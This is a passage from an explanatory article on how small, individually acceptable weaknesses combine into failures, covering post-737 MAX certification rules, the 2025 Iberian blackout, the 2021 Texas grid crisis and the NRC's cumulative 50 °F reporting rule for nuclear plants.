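In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require a safety assessment of each significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must consider realistic pilot response times and effects on the whole aircraft, and the manufacturer must update it after later significant changes. The update requirement would have covered the 2016 increase in the MCAS limit if the FAA had considered that increase significant.

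In 2022, Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a deadline for modern cockpit alerting systems. In return, it required all versions to have an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft must comply within one year of the FAA's certification of the MAX 10, and aircraft already in service within three years.

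The FAA rewrote its main system safety rule in August 2024. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to hurry, because an advisory group had proposed changes in about 2001 and manufacturers could still use what the panel called "geriatric guidance". The rule now states that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. It also sets limits for pairs of failures that could be catastrophic together if one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The new rule covers new applications, so in 2026 the MAX 8 and MAX 9 still fly under approvals that predate it.

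The new rule requires manufacturers to assess combined failures and interactions between systems, as the old one did. The old rule required them to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems" and to analyse multiple failures and the warnings given to the crew. KNKT found a possible gap between the old rule and a separate one on pilot error, because a malfunction could lead to a mistake that neither review would catch. It asked the FAA to look for problems that people might miss by considering the rules separately.

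The ban on single failures would not necessarily have stopped the original MCAS design. It applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had rated the MCAS failure as major because it expected pilots to correct it. The 2020 law addresses that weakness more directly by requiring manufacturers to assume realistic pilot response times. However, neither the law nor the rule specifically requires a manufacturer to repeat its assessment with several assumptions wrong at once, for example with a late response, incomplete trimming and a missing alert.

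## The 2025 Iberian blackout: several weak defences against high voltage

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. Restoring it took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. It was the first blackout on the European grid caused by voltage that was too high.

A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel found no single root cause (ENTSO-E media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). Spain had several defences against high voltage, and all were weak at the same time. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, none of these weaknesses alone would have brought down the system. Some were large and had existed for years, so "small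 reductions" describes them only loosely, but they all mattered in one failure scenario, a fast rise in voltage.

### Reactive power

European grids use alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second. Most of the power does useful work, such as heating a kettle. Reactive power is energy that equipment stores briefly in electric or magnetic fields and returns to the grid within each cycle. It does no net work, but it strongly affects voltage. By convention, coils, including those in motors and transformers, absorb reactive power, and capacitors produce it. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr).

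Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage because the reactive current it draws causes a voltage drop across lines and transformers. If the equipment disconnects, that drop disappears and the voltage rises. The percentage rise is roughly the lost absorption divided by the local short-circuit power, a measure of how strongly the surrounding grid resists voltage changes. For example, at a 400-kilovolt (kV) substation with a short-circuit power of 10,000 megavolt-amperes, losing 165 MVAr of absorption raises the voltage by about 1.65%, or 7 kV.

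A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that it produces a roughly constant amount but absorbs an amount that depends on the square of the current. Halving the current therefore cuts absorption by three-quarters, and a lightly loaded line raises the voltage because it produces more reactive power than it absorbs. High voltage is also a local problem, so a power station in northern Spain can do little about it in the south.

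### Half an hour of oscillations

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, much of it in the south-west. At 12:03 power and voltage began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and the swings lasted five minutes. The panel traced them to a power converter, the electronics that connect a solar plant or battery to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22 a slower, more familiar oscillation occurred, in which the Iberian grid swung against the grid in eastern Europe.

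Spanish and French operators responded with measures from an agreed protocol, reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, ten of them at 400 kV by Bialek's count. The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

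By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within its limits. The operators had dealt with the oscillations correctly, but doing so had reduced the margin against high voltage.

### The defences against high voltage

Elsewhere in Europe, operators keep the 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. Spain's rules let it reach 435 kV on occasion. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which they could disconnect was zero for some plants and 5 kV for others. With a limit of 420 kV, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV.

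Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they generated. They therefore did not absorb more when the voltage rose, and they absorbed less when their output fell, which pushed the voltage up. Many of them could have controlled voltage instead. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had required this capability for many years but did not use it. Portugal did use it, and no Portuguese generators disconnected until the last seconds. This is at best suggestive evidence that voltage control helped, because the trouble started in southern Spain.

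Voltage control therefore depended mainly on conventional power stations, which can adjust their reactive power continuously. Only ten were controlling voltage that day, which was fewer than usual, and few of those were in the south. They were supposed to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but several did not. Some appeared to be using the manufacturer's default settings instead of the full range in the grid code. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that missed its target paid no penalty.

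Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power. Operators had connected about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity by 12:32, but they had to decide which reactors to connect first and switch them by hand, so they could not connect the rest in time.

Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant before high voltage damages it. Some plants had thresholds lower than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Others measured the voltage in the local network that linked them to the transmission grid, and that voltage could be too high while the transmission voltage was still acceptable.

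Grid operators could not see or control most solar installations below 1 megawatt (MW), many of them on rooftops. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that these systems tended to disconnect when the transmission voltage rose. According to pv magazine, distribution companies had no measurements of these systems' output, so nobody could have told the control room how much generation it was about to lose.

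### From Granada to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical power factor of 0.98 this would have removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, some for unknown reasons. The net demand of local distribution grids also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels had disconnected and their buildings were drawing from the grid instead.

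The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada that linked wind and solar plants to the grid. The plants had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so their loss removed more absorption than the whole 500 MW reduction before it.

The voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which was acceptable even by the stricter European standard. The protection responded to the voltage on the other side, in the 220 kV network. Spain's 435 kV limit therefore does not directly explain the first disconnection, although a lower limit might have led operators to keep more reactive power in reserve that morning.

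Nineteen seconds later, at 12:33:16, two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW of solar generation. Within the next two seconds, another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnected in five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage, because the plants stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines that had carried their output became more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then disconnected more plants. Including the earlier reduction by large renewable plants, Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW in 78 seconds.

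The panel's root-cause tree, a diagram that traces the blackout to its causes, includes this feedback. Lightly loaded lines, the narrow voltage margin, renewable plants that didn't respond to voltage changes, conventional plants that controlled voltage ineffectively, and manually switched reactors all contributed to the fast rise in voltage. The rise disconnected generators that had been absorbing reactive power, and losing that absorption raised the voltage further.

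Several plant owners told the panel that they had no fault records, and the panel could not determine why some plants had disconnected. Some of the 928 MW may have disconnected for reasons other than high voltage, but the overall explanation doesn't depend on every one of these plants.

At 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and by 12:33:24 the peninsula was isolated and its grid had collapsed.

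### What the security checks left out

Grid operators routinely test whether the system meets the N-1 criterion, which requires it to survive the loss of any one line, transformer or power station. A grid can meet this criterion and still be close to a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

In an N-1 test, the analyst removes one item at a time, assumes that everything else stays connected, and calculates where the power flows and voltages settle. If the item is the Granada transformer, the grid loses 355 MW, which a system of Spain's size can easily replace. The calculation does not show whether the resulting rise in voltage would disconnect plants near Badajoz.

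Alalem Albustami and Taha explain why the usual software would not have detected this. Operators monitor voltage on the transmission grid, but a plant's protection often measures it on the far side of a transformer. The standard calculation also covers only the steady state after a disturbance, not the seconds in which protection acts. More detailed simulations can cover those seconds, but they require each plant's protection settings and take too long to run for every possible event.

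Little that happened before the generators began to disconnect qualified as an incident on the official scale for grid incidents. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). A voltage deviation must last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation under the scale, so Spain formally had none. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

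### Why load shedding did not help

When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls. Automatic load shedding then disconnects groups of customers to reduce demand to match supply. In Spain and Portugal it began at 12:33:19 and worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage.

Disconnecting customers, known as load shedding, probably raised the voltage further. Motors in homes and factories absorb reactive power, and the lines supplying them absorb more as they carry more current. Load shedding removed both. Bialek describes further rises in voltage and further losses of generation after load shedding started. A circuit that supplies customers may also connect solar panels, so disconnecting it can remove generation that the grid needs.

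By then, any version of load shedding would probably have been too late to save the system. The panel recommended that future defence plans detect fast changes in voltage and respond to them before the frequency falls.

### What would have stopped the cascade

The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. In the last 38 seconds, manual switching was too slow, and only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage. Such equipment includes generators with voltage control, the converters on direct-current links, and STATCOMs, which are electronic devices that can absorb or produce reactive power within a fraction of a second.

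More inertia would not have been enough to prevent the blackout, although many commentators blamed a lack of it because solar panels have no spinning parts. Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning turbines and generators to changes in speed, and it slows the fall in frequency when a grid loses generation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the panel found Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. The cascade too quickly weakened the forces that hold generators in step, and extra spinning mass absorbs no reactive power.

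Running more conventional power stations in the south might have prevented the blackout. These stations provide both inertia and voltage control, but the benefit would have come from the voltage control, which suitably equipped solar plants could also have supplied.

*The Race between Protection and Control* (Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) simulated overvoltage cascades on four model grids to examine how much fast control a grid needs. In one example, a large customer disconnects and the voltage at a nearby plant rises past its protection threshold. After 0.16 seconds, the plant's protection disconnects it, and nine more plants then disconnect. If plants together absorb an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage falls back below the threshold after 0.13 seconds and all ten stay connected.

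Across 108 such events, simulated with disconnection delays of 0.16 seconds and 1 second, plants disconnected 1,363 times without extra control and never with it, at least within the two seconds simulated. With the 1-second delay, nearly half of the cases in which a plant was at risk needed no action because the voltage fell in time by itself. If protection acted within 20 milliseconds, some plants disconnected before any control could respond. Spanish plants that disconnected instantly therefore lacked the safety margin that a delay provides.

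The researchers deliberately started their model grids close to the voltage limits, and for their main results they assumed that protection resets as soon as the voltage falls below its threshold. The results therefore show how a cascade can stop, but they don't establish how much reserve Spain needed.

### What the rules allowed

Most of the weaknesses complied with the rules, and the rules required one of them.

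| Weakness on April 28 | Status under the rules |
|---|---|
| Voltage up to 435 kV | Allowed in Spain |
| Renewables at fixed power factor | Required |
| Sudden changes in renewable output | Allowed for plants without a limit on how fast output could change |
| Slow voltage response from conventional plants | Allowed, since no rule set a speed |
| Conventional plants off target more than 25% of the time | Breach, unless the plant had an exemption |
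| Manually switched reactors | Allowed |
| Protection thresholds below the required voltage | Breach |

If every plant had obeyed the rules, fewer would have disconnected early and the conventional stations would have absorbed more reactive power. That might have prevented the blackout, but Spain would still have had a narrow voltage margin, renewables that did not respond to voltage and reactors that operators had to switch by hand.

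Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, had already noticed the problem with renewables. According to UKERC, it was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rule when the blackout happened.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's task was technical, and it explicitly declined to assign liability. Others have been less reluctant.

The Spanish government published its own findings in June 2025. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that they included planning failures and pointed to Red Eléctrica. The company had scheduled ten conventional plants to control voltage that day. The number that ran was the lowest since the start of the year, according to *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* (Industrial News).

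Red Eléctrica (2025) replied that it had scheduled enough plants to control the voltage and that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. It blamed power stations that had disconnected improperly. Solar industry groups pointed out that the rules at the time did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage.

The panel's findings support part of each account. As Red Eléctrica maintained, conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some generators disconnected too early. But Red Eléctrica's control room had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power it had requested and what plants were delivering. An operator who could see that gap might have called on more plants or connected reactors earlier.

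Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened cases against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. Only three cases, against the utility Iberdrola, a company called ANAT and Red Eléctrica's owner, Redeia, allege "very serious" infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). By early December the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines. These were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

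Companies can be fined for breaking the rules, but not for weaknesses that the rules permitted. The CNMC, which is judging the companies, was also part of the regulatory system they operated under.

### Changes since the blackout

Spain revised its voltage-control procedure on June 12, 2025, to let renewable plants take part, pv Europe reports, and Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising individual plants. This is the clearest change, and it is in line with the panel's later recommendation that generators stop using fixed power factors wherever possible.

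Red Eléctrica has also run more gas-fired plants to stabilise the grid, which restores some of the missing margin but is expensive. In November 2026 the regulator cut the company's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, citing this use of gas and errors in the company's forecasts, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The company was therefore penalised partly for restoring margin, although the regulator may have had good reason to want a cheaper method.

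New equipment will take longer. Red Eléctrica has proposed spending an additional €607 million on controlling voltage and oscillations. Monforte (2026) reports in *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas* that the regulator responded by criticising the company for not making investments it had already planned.

The panel's other recommendations include keeping Spain's voltage below 420 kV, switching reactors automatically, checking the protection settings at each plant and making small solar systems tolerate brief high voltage. All of them are voluntary, and Spain's progress on them is less clear. The panel also wanted the power stations that restart a dead grid to be tested realistically every three years. In October 2026 the regulator warned that Spain had never fully tested its restoration process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red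 Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

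## Texas, February 2021: power plants assumed to fail independently

In February 2021 the Texas grid came within minutes of collapse because it was short of generation. Planners had expected a large surplus that winter, partly because they assumed power plants would fail independently of one another. But extreme cold disabled many plants in the same few days, cut off fuel to others and raised demand to a record.

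### How planners size a reserve

Power plants sometimes break down, so grid operators arrange for more capacity than the highest demand they expect. *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (Murphy, Apt and colleagues, 2018) describes how planners usually calculate this reserve. They work out the fraction of time that each plant was unexpectedly out of action in recent years. They then combine these fractions into a probability distribution for the total capacity available and compare it with forecast demand. The most common target in North America is a shortage on no more than one day in ten years.

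The first step reduces each plant's years of history to one number and discards the dates. Without the dates, the later steps cannot account for plants that failed on the same night, so the calculation treats their failures as independent.

Suppose a small grid has ten plants of 100 MW each, and each is out of action 5% of the time. Demand reaches 700 MW on 100 evenings a year, so the grid runs short only if at least four plants are out together. If failures are independent, the probability that exactly k plants are out is

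C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants from ten. Adding the results for four or more plants gives 0.10%. Over 100 evenings this comes to about 0.1 shortages a year, or one in ten years, so the grid appears to meet the target.

Now suppose one of the 100 evenings falls in a cold spell. The cold raises every plant's outage rate to 25% and demand to 800 MW, so three failures are enough to cause a shortage. The table shows the chance of a shortage on a single evening.

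| | 5% outage rate | 25% outage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of 700 MW | 0.10% | 22% |
| Demand of 800 MW | 1.2% | 47% |

Together, the two effects add about twice as much risk as the sum of what each adds alone. If the outage rate on the other 99 evenings is 4.8%, each plant's average is still 5%, so the planner's calculation doesn't change. But the grid now has 0.56 shortages a year, more than five times the target, and 84% of them fall on the one cold evening. Similarly, the storm accounted for most of the risk in the earlier example of three flood barriers.

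Extra capacity also helps less than the planner expects. The planner, assuming independent failures, calculates that an eleventh plant makes a shortage nine times less likely. On the cold evening, it lowers the chance only from 47% to 29%, because the new plant may freeze too.

### What happened in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The fullest account of its emergency is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards.

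On the evening of February 14, demand in ERCOT reached 69,871 MW, a winter record. Plants began to fail faster around midnight, and at 1:20 a.m. operators started disconnecting customers to balance supply and demand. The grid's frequency kept falling, to a level that would trigger automatic protection if it lasted nine minutes. The protection would have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generators, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators raised the frequency above that level after a little more than four minutes.

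For the next two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the record demand. At the worst point, operators had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages.

The inquiry also covered neighbouring grids to the north and east. Across the whole area, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost part of their output or failed to start, a total of 4,124 times. Freezing caused 44.2% of these failures and fuel problems 31.4%, nearly all of them shortages of natural gas. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21%. These faults also became more common as the temperature fell, even though they resemble the random breakdowns that planners assume.

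Of the freezing failures, 81% happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. A reviewer who compared each plant's limit with the weather forecast would therefore have approved most of the units that later froze. The inquiry recommended that owners allow for wind and freezing rain when they state these limits, since both can stop equipment that would keep working at the same temperature in still, dry air.

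### ERCOT's worst case

Three months before the storm, ERCOT (2020) published its winter assessment. ERCOT expected 82,513 MW of resources and a peak demand of 57,699 MW, a reserve of 43%. It also tested several bad scenarios, and the worst combined extreme demand with extreme plant outages.

| | Expected winter | ERCOT's worst case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 MW | 67,208 MW | about 76,800 MW |
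| Capacity out of action | 8,616 MW | 13,953 MW | about 34,000 MW |
| Result | 16,198 MW to spare | 1,352 MW to spare | up to 20,000 MW disconnected |

The 2021 demand figure comes from S&P Global (2021) and must include demand that the grid could not serve. ERCOT's outage figures cover only conventional plants, while the 34,000 MW also includes wind and solar output that operators had expected. Even so, outages account for about two-thirds of the gap between the worst case and what happened, and demand accounts for the rest.

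ERCOT based its estimate of extreme demand on the winter of 2011, when a severe cold spell also caused blackouts in Texas. But it based its estimate of extreme power plant outages mainly on the three winters before 2020, using a level that outages had exceeded on about one weekday morning in 20. Its worst case therefore combined the demand of a severe cold spell with the plant breakdowns of much milder weather.

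The worst case also left out low wind. ERCOT calculated that unusually weak wind would remove another 5,279 MW, but tested this only with normal demand and typical outages. Subtracting that loss from the worst case's 1,352 MW surplus leaves a shortage of 3,927 MW. This calculation would have shown that the grid could run short, though not the scale of the disaster.

ERCOT was slow to use the new evidence. For the following winter, ERCOT (2022) excluded the outages of late February 2021 from its base case because the storm was exceptional. It assumed 8,988 MW of plant outages, only slightly more than before. This was defensible, because a base case is supposed to describe an ordinary winter. ERCOT also added a scenario with extremely low wind and solar output. But the highest demand in any of its scenarios was 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW below demand during the February 2021 storm.

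### How the cold linked plants, gas and demand

Frozen equipment at power plants would have been serious by itself, but the cold also reduced the supply of gas, which Texas depends on heavily. Wells and processing plants froze, and some producers closed wells in advance to protect them. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana reached its lowest point on February 17, at less than half its January average.

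Households needed more gas for heating at the same time. Many power plants buy gas or pipeline space under "non-firm" contracts, which are cheaper but let the supplier cut them off when others have a prior claim. NYISO's *Winter Storm Fern, Cold Front Test New York's Grid* (2026) describes the same problem in New York, where heating customers have priority in a cold snap and plants without firm supply can run short just as demand for electricity peaks. Non-firm contracts work well on most days, so the risk barely shows in a plant's average record.

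The blackouts then made the gas shortage worse. To reduce electricity demand, operators disconnected circuits, including some that powered gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants. Load shedding probably also worsened the 2025 blackout in Spain.

Imports depended on how far the cold extended. The grids next to ERCOT were also short of power, but they could import from the east, where the weather was milder, and those transfers peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. These neighboring grids disconnected far less demand than Texas did. ERCOT's grid is almost separate from the rest of the country and could import little more than 1,000 MW.

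### Evidence that plants fail together

Evidence against independent failures was available before the storm. In a 2018 study, Murphy and colleagues used more than two million records of outages and other events that plant owners had reported to NERC between 2012 and 2015. The records covered about 8,000 generating units, which made up 85% of capacity in the United States and Canada, but not wind or solar. The researchers used them to reconstruct each unit's available capacity in every hour.

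To test for independence, the researchers divided each unit's history into blocks of time and shuffled each unit's blocks separately. This preserved how often and for how long each unit failed, but removed any tendency for units to fail at the same time. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times and compared the results with the real record. In six of eight regions, large combined outages were more common than independent failures could plausibly explain. This remained true in five regions after they excluded data from Hurricane Sandy and the very cold January of 2014. A second test, which simulated random failures at each unit's average rate, rejected independence in seven regions.

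Texas failed both tests and was one of four regions where a reserve sized by assuming independent failures would have missed the reliability target. Its clusters of failures came in spring, summer and autumn, with none in the sampled winters. The study therefore gave Texas planners evidence that the independence assumption was wrong, but not that winter was the greatest danger. The researchers warned that four years of data were too few to rule out clusters that had not yet appeared.

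Murphy, Sowell and Apt then examined whether weather could explain the pattern. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (2019) uses 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. In their model, each generator's chance of failing or recovering in the next hour depends on the temperature and on total demand. The model treats generators as failing independently once temperature and demand are known, but many can still fail in the same week because they share the same weather.

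The researchers fitted the model to data up to 2015 and used it to estimate outages from 2016 to 2018, given the temperature and demand in each hour. The correlation between estimated and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the standard method. Every type of plant except nuclear was less reliable in extreme cold than on average, especially gas and diesel plants. Using the standard method to set reserves would have provided too little for about ten events and too much for most of the remaining time.

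The model's largest underestimates were for Hurricane Sandy, which was not a temperature event, and for January 2014, when plants ran out of fuel. Underestimating failures from fuel shortages is a serious limitation, since gas shortages caused 27% of the failures in 2021. According to *A National View of Correlated Outage Risks* (Deyoe, 2024), planning methods still did not adequately capture fuel disruptions and temperature-related failures.

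### Winter rules for power plants

One response is for owners to weatherise plants so that they are less likely to fail in the cold, for example by insulating and heating exposed pipes and instruments. In the ten-plant example, lowering the cold-weather outage rate from 25% to 10% reduces the chance of a shortage on the cold evening from 47% to 7%, a much larger improvement than adding an eleventh plant.

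FERC and NERC had recommended such measures after the storm of 2011 but did not require them. Ten years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT had no winter plan. The 2021 inquiry therefore asked for mandatory standards that would require owners to protect the parts most vulnerable to cold, train staff every year and correct the cause of any freezing failure. Owners would also have to tell the grid operator how much capacity it could rely on in the forecast weather, which a yearly average does not show.

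Texas introduced its own weatherisation standard for power plants in October 2021, when weatherisation was still voluntary for gas producers. ERCOT now inspects plants and transmission equipment, and planned at least 450 inspections for the winter of 2025–26. FERC's *2025 Long Term Reliability Assessment Presentation* (2026) lists national standards for cold weather and one that requires transmission planners to consider extreme temperatures.

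### Ratings for the riskiest hours

The other response is to change how much each plant counts towards the reserve. Under the old method, a 100 MW plant with an average outage rate of 5% counts as 95 MW. The 2019 study suggested using the plant's outage rate in extreme weather instead, so that owners earn less for capacity that tends to fail when the grid most needs it.

PJM now rates plants by their effective load carrying capability. This is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would reduce the risk of shortages as much as the plant does. An extra plant prevents a shortage only on evenings when the grid would otherwise be one plant short. In the ten-plant example, the cold evening accounts for 0.25 such occasions a year and all the other evenings together for 0.08. The plant is available 75% of the time in the cold and 95.2% otherwise, so its rating is

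(0.25 × 75% + 0.08 × 95.2%) / 0.33 = 80%

and the plant counts as 80 MW instead of 95.

One objection is that such a rating depends on very few storms. If the plants' true outage rate in the cold is 15% instead of 25%, the rating rises from 80 to 89 MW, and a planner may have only one or two comparable storms to judge which rate is right. The next storm may also affect plants differently. Gas plants had a worse record than coal plants in the cold, but during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, 18% of PJM's coal capacity was out, compared with only 12% of its gas capacity, according to congressional testimony by Goggin (2026), a consultant.

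Plant owners can also reasonably object if a rating reflects failures they have since fixed, or if reliable and unreliable plants of the same class get the same rating. A plant's rating also depends on demand and on the rest of the fleet, so it can change even if the plant does not. This makes it hard for investors to predict what a new plant will earn.

Lower ratings also mean a grid needs more plants to meet the same target, which is expensive when capacity is scarce. Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, reported that PJM's July 2026 capacity auction reached its price cap and that PJM's reserve shortfall grew. This objection is weaker, because a high rating would not have kept the plants running in a storm.

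Adding up plants' ratings is misleading even if each rating is accurate. Ten plants rated at 80 MW each appear to supply 800 MW, exactly the demand on the cold evening, but the chance of a shortage that evening is still 47%. Planners have to rate each plant and also set the total reserve with a model that includes the cold spell.

### The winters of 2025 and 2026

A series of storms in January 2025 tested the new rules, and no grid operator had to disconnect customers. *January 2025 Arctic Events* (FERC and NERC, 2025) reports that unplanned outages in Texas peaked at 13,990 MW, compared with 34,290 MW in 2021. Owners had reported a cause for fewer than half of the failures across the eastern and Texas grids. Freezing caused 18% of the failures with a known cause, down from 44% in the 2021 storm. Batteries supplied 3,800 MW to the Texas grid at peak times.

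The weather in Texas was also much milder in the 2025 storms than in 2021. Temperatures there stayed at or below freezing for an average of 1.7 days in the worst of the 2025 storms, compared with 6.4 days in 2021. Weatherisation probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much, and Texas has not had another week like that of February 2021 to test its plants.

Winter Storm Fern was a harder test for much of the country. Outages during Fern and a later storm were about as large as in January 2025, and FERC again reported no major disruption. FERC credited the cold-weather standards and better preparation, but also emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more generation available. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said the difficulties had brought the system "close to the edge".

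Demand was also lower than operators had feared. In Texas, ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that cloud cover kept some areas warmer than forecast and that closed schools and businesses used less power. ERCOT never declared an energy emergency. PJM had its worst sustained cold since the 1990s, but Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that temperatures there were also higher than expected and that closures reduced electricity use.

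For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 MW of capacity for a peak demand of about 147,500 MW and exports of 3,200 MW. That leaves about 31,700 MW, or 17% of capacity, to cover plants that fail. In the cold of January 2014, more than 20% of PJM's capacity was unavailable at the peak. The same share of the 2026–27 capacity would be over 36,000 MW, and PJM would have to make up the difference with imports, cuts in exports or customers willing to use less.

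## Nuclear power: rules that add up small changes

The US rule 10 CFR 50.46 requires nuclear power companies to add up small changes instead of judging each one alone. It covers the calculation of how hot a reactor's fuel would become if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. When changes to that calculation and errors in it add up to more than 50 °F (28 °C), the company has 30 days to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, companies can make many physical changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, and they evaluate each change separately. In July 2026 the NRC proposed adding an optional test to 50.59 that would limit both the added risk from each change and the plant's total risk.

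### Loss-of-coolant accidents

The fuel in most power reactors is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries away the heat. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the reactor shuts down, so the water has to keep flowing. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The largest such accident that companies must analyse is a complete break of the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both broken ends.

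Every plant has an emergency system that would pump in more water. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, 50.46) requires companies to calculate how well this system would work for breaks of different sizes and locations. The hottest cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Hot cladding reacts with steam, which turns the metal into a brittle oxide and releases hydrogen and more heat. Cladding that becomes too brittle can shatter when the emergency water reaches it, releasing much of the fuel. The rule therefore also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness, and hydrogen to 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

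These figures come from computer models, because nobody can check them by breaking a pipe in a working reactor. A company may use a model with deliberately pessimistic features that the NRC prescribes, or a realistic one that accounts for uncertainty. With a realistic model, the company must show a high probability, which the NRC takes to mean 95%, of staying within the limits.

### The 50 °F test

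Companies keep correcting and improving these models, and each change can move the calculated peak temperature. Under 50.46, a change or error is significant if it moves the temperature by more than 50 °F. A series of smaller ones is also significant if the absolute values of their temperature shifts add up to more than 50 °F, so decreases count as much as increases.

Suppose an accepted model gives a peak of 2,000 °F. The company corrects an error in the water flow, which raises the peak by 20 °F. It then improves its model of steam cooling, which lowers the peak by 15 °F, and updates the fuel's properties, which raises it by 18 °F. The net effect is 20 − 15 + 18 = 23 °F, and the new peak of 2,023 °F is well below the limit. But the absolute sizes add up to 20 + 15 + 18 = 53 °F, so the company must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action needed to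 show compliance. After the first two changes the total was only 35 °F, and an annual report would have been enough.

The regulation does not include a reason for using absolute values, but one advantage is that the total stays the same even if the direction of an effect is wrong. All three figures are estimates, and if the new steam model actually raises the peak by 15 °F instead of lowering it, the true increase is 53 °F, the same as the total used in the test. The root sum of squares is only 31 °F.

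Adding absolute values also shows how far a model has moved from the one the NRC accepted. Ten corrections of 30 °F, five up and five down, leave the calculated peak temperature unchanged, but the model has changed a great deal, and the corrections might not cancel for a different fuel or a different break.

The drawback is that the test counts overestimates of the peak the same way as underestimates. A company that discovers it has overestimated the peak by 60 °F must report this within 30 days, even though the plant has more margin than the company had calculated. A high total is therefore better evidence that a calculation needs redoing than that a plant has become less safe.

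The original rule dates from January 1974. The NRC added the 50 °F test in 1988, when it also began to accept realistic models.

### What the 50 °F test leaves out

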